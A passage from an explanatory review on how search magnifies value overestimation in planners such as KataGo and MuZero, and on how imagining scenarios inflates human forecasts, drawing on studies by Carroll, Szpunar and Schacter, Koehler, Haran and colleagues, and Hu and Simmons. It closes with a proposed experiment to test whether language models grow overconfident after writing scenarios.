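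On the Gym tasks, search greatly lowered the score without pessimism but slightly raised it with pessimism. Pessimistic search also scored highest of the three methods on both sets of humanoid tasks, though acting without search was still slightly better on the Control Suite. Using two value networks instead of ten removed most of the benefit of pessimism on the Gym tasks, where the score fell by 0.63, and on the humanoid tasks with hands, where it fell by 0.40.

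Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than making the model more accurate. Their comparison of MR.Q and TD-MPC2 shows that model accuracy doesn't determine whether search helps, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Hamrick and colleagues provide more direct support because they changed only the model. On familiar tasks, switching MuZero to the real simulator and searching more raised its median performance by only about 2 percentage points.

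Pessimistic values help a planner choose, but they aren't calibrated. The lowest of ten estimates is deliberately too low, so a planner that reported it as its expected result would usually be underconfident. A developer who needs both good choices and accurate confidence should estimate the confidence separately.

### When long simulations are accurate

Long simulations don't always go wrong. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) trained a model of a cart that must move left and right to keep a pole upright. The training data came from random pushes, with the pole falling after 22 steps on average. They then used the model to simulate 1,000 steps.

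The simulation drifted away from what really happened when the pushes were fixed in advance, but stayed close to it when a control policy reacted to each simulated state. If the model makes the pole lean slightly too far, the policy pushes the cart to correct it, which stops the error from growing.

The long rollouts predicted the policy's results with a typical error of 3.9, on a scale where a perfect run scores about 100. A common method that learns values directly from the data, without simulating, had an error of 26.1. When the rollouts were used to learn a policy, about 23 percent of training rounds produced one that always balanced the pole, compared with 4 percent for the standard method, though the standard method ran for ten times as many rounds.

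This result is consistent with the decline that Hamrick and colleagues saw. Wissmann and colleagues' accuracy test evaluated one given policy, so it involved no search that could favor plans whose value the model overestimated. Pole balancing is also unusually easy to simulate, because a good policy keeps returning the system to the same few states. Still, their result shows that length alone doesn't make a simulation inaccurate.

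### Matching the correction to the search

More search corrects a mistake if some simulated future exposes it, as when KataGo's search reaches the capture of the ring. It also averages out random differences between rollouts, but not a misjudgement that affects every future it examines. When errors differ between options, a wider search tends to magnify them, because it has more chances to find a greatly overrated option.

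A correction for overconfidence therefore has to match the amount of search, just as with a language model's reasoning budget. In the example with options of equal value, a planner should subtract 1.54 from its best estimate if it compares ten options and 3.24 if it compares 1,000. KataGo's mistake about rings is harder to correct this way, because a developer who fitted the correction on KataGo's ordinary games would have seen few of the positions that fool it.

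## Forecasts made after imagining scenarios

A Go program simulates moves under the game's real rules, so its search can turn up facts that the program had missed. People who imagine a future event have no exact simulator and draw mostly on what they already know and believe, yet imagining the event often makes them expect it more. Considering other outcomes can weaken this effect, though not every way of doing so works.

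### Imagining a single outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not show this effect. In both experiments, asking some students to also explain the imagined event made no further difference.

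Other researchers found similar effects for events in people's own lives. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) describes experiments in which people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease, and later thought such events more likely to happen to them. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) ran some of these experiments, and *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites their work as evidence that imagining an event can change what people do as well as what they believe.

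The effect occurs even when people know the event is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman describe a 1977 experiment in which participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a later event, such as the patient's suicide, might have happened. After explaining the event, they judged it more likely.

Most of these experiments compare people's expectations with each other rather than with what happened, so they show that imagining a scenario changes a forecast, but not that it makes the forecast worse. Someone who starts out too pessimistic could become better calibrated by imagining success.

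### Imagining the same event again

Szpunar and Schacter tested the effect of repetition directly. Thirty students each listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into 90 sets of one person, one place and one object. A week later, the students had 12.5 seconds per set to imagine an event that could happen within five years. A third of the events had to be positive, a third negative and a third neutral.

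The next day, the students imagined half of the events three more times, with instructions not to add any details. After a break they imagined all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5. They had therefore imagined some events once that day and others four times:

| Average plausibility | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive events | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative events | 2.27 | 2.77 |
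| Neutral events | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repeatedly imagining positive and negative events made them seem more plausible to the students. The small rise for neutral events could be due to chance. The students learned nothing new about any of these events between the first simulation and the last, so they had no evidence to justify changing their ratings.

After one simulation that day, the students rated neutral events as the most plausible and negative ones as the least, but after four, the ratings for neutral, positive and negative events were almost the same. The order after one simulation matched what 15 of the students expected of their daily lives over the next five years, which was 44 percent neutral experiences, 38 percent positive and 18 percent negative. If those expectations were roughly right, repetition made the ratings less informative as well as higher. However, nobody checked whether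 the events happened, and a plausibility rating isn't a probability.

Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in how easily the events came to mind, how detailed they were and how arousing they felt. The correlation was strongest for arousal, at 0.59. The experiment can't show which of these, if any, caused the change. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a later brain-imaging experiment, again found higher plausibility ratings for events that people had imagined more often (2.93 against 2.60).

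Personal goals seem to be different. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, had 187 students list their goals and rate how likely they were to achieve the nine most important. One group then imagined achieving each goal three times, for 15 seconds each. Other groups imagined unrelated positive events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters on a screen. Imagining success didn't raise its rated likelihood, although students with more symptoms of depression felt more in control of their goals after either kind of positive imagining. This may be because people have already thought about their main goals many times, so three more simulations add little, whereas the events in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment were new to the students.

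### Treating a scenario as true

Carroll explained his results by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as likely if it comes to mind easily. Koehler proposed a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people imagine an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and then assessing how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they interpret and look for evidence with that outcome in mind and neglect the alternatives.

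Bayes' rule shows what such a person leaves out. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the odds after seeing the evidence are

$$\frac{\Pr(H\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{\Pr(E\mid H)}{\Pr(E\mid\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a candidate who had an even chance of winning starts drawing large crowds. If eventual winners draw such crowds 80 percent of the time and eventual losers draw them 60 percent of the time, the crowds raise the odds of winning only to 4 to 3, or a 57 percent chance. A person who imagines the victory notices the 80 percent but may never consider how often losing candidates draw such crowds.

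On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, even if nobody asks them to imagine anything. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, found that just naming an outcome can be enough. They showed 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, on seeing one word, would say the other as the first word that came to mind. Earlier surveys provided the true percentages:

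| Word pairs | True percentage | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 8 |
| Weakly associated | 4 | 62 |
| Strongly associated | 24 | 79 |

The students put the three groups in the right order, but they all overestimated, predicting 50 percent on average when the true average was 9 percent. Koriat and colleagues think seeing the second word draws attention to whatever connects it with the first. A person who saw only the first word might have thought of dozens of other replies.

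The same process can make several mutually exclusive outcomes all seem likely, because each one draws attention to different evidence in its favour. The probabilities people give these outcomes can then add up to more than 100 percent.

### Explaining more than one outcome

If people overrate an outcome because they neglect the alternatives, making them consider an alternative should help. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had participants write down reasons for and against both before stating their confidence. According to *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), people became less confident when they considered evidence against the answer they had chosen.

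Hirt and Markman asked why this works, using events with more than two possible outcomes. They give the example of a child who moves from special education into an ordinary class, and whose schoolwork may then improve, stay the same or get worse. Suppose some people explain why it might improve and then why it might stay the same, while others explain why it might get worse and then why it might stay the same. Hirt and Markman compared three explanations, which predict different results:

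| What people do after explaining two outcomes | Forecasts of the two groups | Confidence in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two outcomes | The first group is more optimistic | High |
| Become confused | Both choose the middle of the scale | Low |
| Go on to imagine further outcomes | Both choose the outcome that is easiest to imagine | High |

Their experiments favoured the last explanation. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, because people then considered other outcomes that nobody had mentioned. The second outcome had to be plausible, however, because an alternative that people find far-fetched gives them little reason to doubt their original view.

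Koriat and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Hoch in which people gave reasons why an event might happen and reasons why it might not. The side they considered first had more influence on their forecasts. Koriat and colleagues also report that their own participants' overestimates persisted despite several attempts to make them consider other outcomes, so this remedy doesn't always work.

### Putting a probability on every outcome

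Haran and colleagues developed a more thorough way to make people consider alternatives. Their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides all possible values into ranges. The person gives each range a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

The researchers then work out a 90 percent interval from the answers. They start with the most probable range and add its neighbours until the total is close to 90 percent, then add enough of the next range to reach it. Suppose someone gives tomorrow's temperature a 5 percent chance of being in the 40s (Fahrenheit), 20 percent for the 50s, 40 percent for the 60s, 25 percent for the 70s and 10 percent for the 80s. The 50s, 60s and 70s add up to 85 percent, and half of the 80s adds the other 5, so the interval runs from 50 to 85 degrees.

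A well-calibrated person's 90 percent intervals should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Haran and colleagues compared SPIES with simply asking for such an interval:

| Intervals containing the true value | Asked for directly | From SPIES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

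SPIES nearly removed the overconfidence in Pittsburgh and reduced it in the other two tests. It did so by widening the intervals, for instance from 18 to 36 years for the presidents. The middle of the interval was no closer to the truth, so people hadn't become better at estimating the value itself.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format caused some of this improvement. A person who sees ten ranges may feel obliged to give most of them some probability, including ranges they think impossible. In two of the paper's experiments, some participants first marked the ranges that might contain the answer. More than 60 percent of them then gave some probability to ranges they hadn't marked.

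To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants in their ten preregistered experiments predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some first assigned probabilities to every range, and then all participants stated how sure they were of their best guess. In one experiment on American football, participants gave their guesses a 60.5 percent chance of being within 5 points of a team's score, but only 37.7 percent were.

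Assigning probabilities usually increased this overconfidence. Two experiments on basketball scores separated it from merely thinking about which outcomes were possible. The table shows how much each task raised the stated chance of being within 5 points, compared with people who did neither:

| Task | First experiment (points) | Second experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the possible ranges | +2.7 | +1.7 |
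| Gave every range a probability | +5.4 | +5.2 |
| Did both | +5.3 | +4.7 |

The increases from marking ranges alone could be due to chance. Hu and Simmons think assigning probabilities reinforces a person's guess. Most participants gave more than half of the total probability to the three ranges nearest their guess and little to the rest, and seeing this may have convinced them their guess was right. The effect was small, and it didn't appear in one experiment. The participants also weren't experts, who might respond differently.

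Both sets of results can be true because they concern different parts of the same estimate. Suppose someone guesses that a team will score 24 points, gives a 70 percent chance to the 11 scores within 5 points of that, and spreads the other 30 percent evenly over 30 more scores. Their 90 percent interval covers 31 scores and may well contain the result nine times in ten. But if only 38 percent of such guesses come within 5 points, the 70 percent is much too high. SPIES may therefore help someone who needs a range that will probably contain the answer, such as a shop deciding how much stock to keep. It is less suitable for deciding how far to trust a single best guess.

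It is doubtful that SPIES also teaches people to make better estimates. Haran and colleagues found that people who had used it to make estimates about some presidents gave wider intervals for other presidents when asked directly (21 years instead of 16). Hu and Simmons later tested for this effect and didn't find it.

### Repeating a scenario and comparing several

A forecast that covers several scenarios needs two kinds of number. One is the chance of the outcome within each scenario s, and the other is the chance of the scenario itself:

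$$\Pr(\text{outcome})=\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(\text{outcome}\mid s)$$

Suppose a government wants to pass a law. The law has a 90 percent chance of passing if the government's party unites, a 20 percent chance if the party splits, and no chance if the vote is postponed. The chances of these scenarios are 20, 50 and 30 percent, so the law's overall chance of passing is 28 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0).

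Someone who imagines only a united party may give the law a 90 percent chance. Imagining that scenario ten more times could refine the 90 percent, but it can't reveal that the party has only a 20 percent chance of uniting. Someone who considers all three scenarios and treats them as equally likely gets 37 percent, which is much closer to the correct probability.

Covering the alternatives therefore removes most of the error in this example, and the rest depends on the weights. Hu and Simmons's participants saw every possible outcome and still gave too much weight to the ones near their guess. Forcing the probabilities to add up to 100 percent prevents several outcomes from all seeming likely, but it doesn't stop one from getting too large a share. To correct the weights, a forecaster needs outside information, such as how often parties in a similar position have united.

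### How to test this on language models

All of these experiments tested people. A language model might respond similarly, because a scenario it writes stays in its context and influences every later token. Bogdan found that reasoning made several models less likely to leave a question open, but he didn't compare their forecasts with what later happened, so his results don't show whether imagining a scenario makes a model overconfident.

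A direct test would use events from after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't have read the outcomes. For each event, the model would give a probability in separate runs: before writing anything, after writing a scenario in which the event happens, after writing one in which it doesn't, and after writing several varied scenarios. In another run, the model would write the same amount about the background without telling a story, so that the researcher could separate the effect of scenarios from that of longer reasoning.

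If forecasts were higher after scenarios in which the event happens than after scenarios in which it doesn't, the choice of scenario would have affected them. Researchers could test this without waiting for the events' outcomes. They could also give human forecasters the same instructions to see whether the scenarios shift people's forecasts more than models' forecasts.

Measuring the damage to accuracy takes many more questions. Suppose a model's forecasts are calibrated and close to 50 percent, and a scenario raises each one by d. The average Brier score rises by d², but chance makes the change on a single question vary with a standard deviation of about d. Over n independent questions, the ratio of the average change to its standard error is

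$$\frac{d^2}{d/\sqrt{n}}=d\sqrt{n}$$

For a change of size d to be twice its standard error, the number of questions must be 4/d². A shift of 5 percentage points, about what Hu and Simmons found for basketball scores, would need around 1,600 questions, and a shift of 10 points would need 400. A study with a hundred questions could easily miss both. If one version of the prompt asks for arguments on both sides, the researcher should also vary which side comes first, since the order affected people's forecasts in Hoch's experiment.
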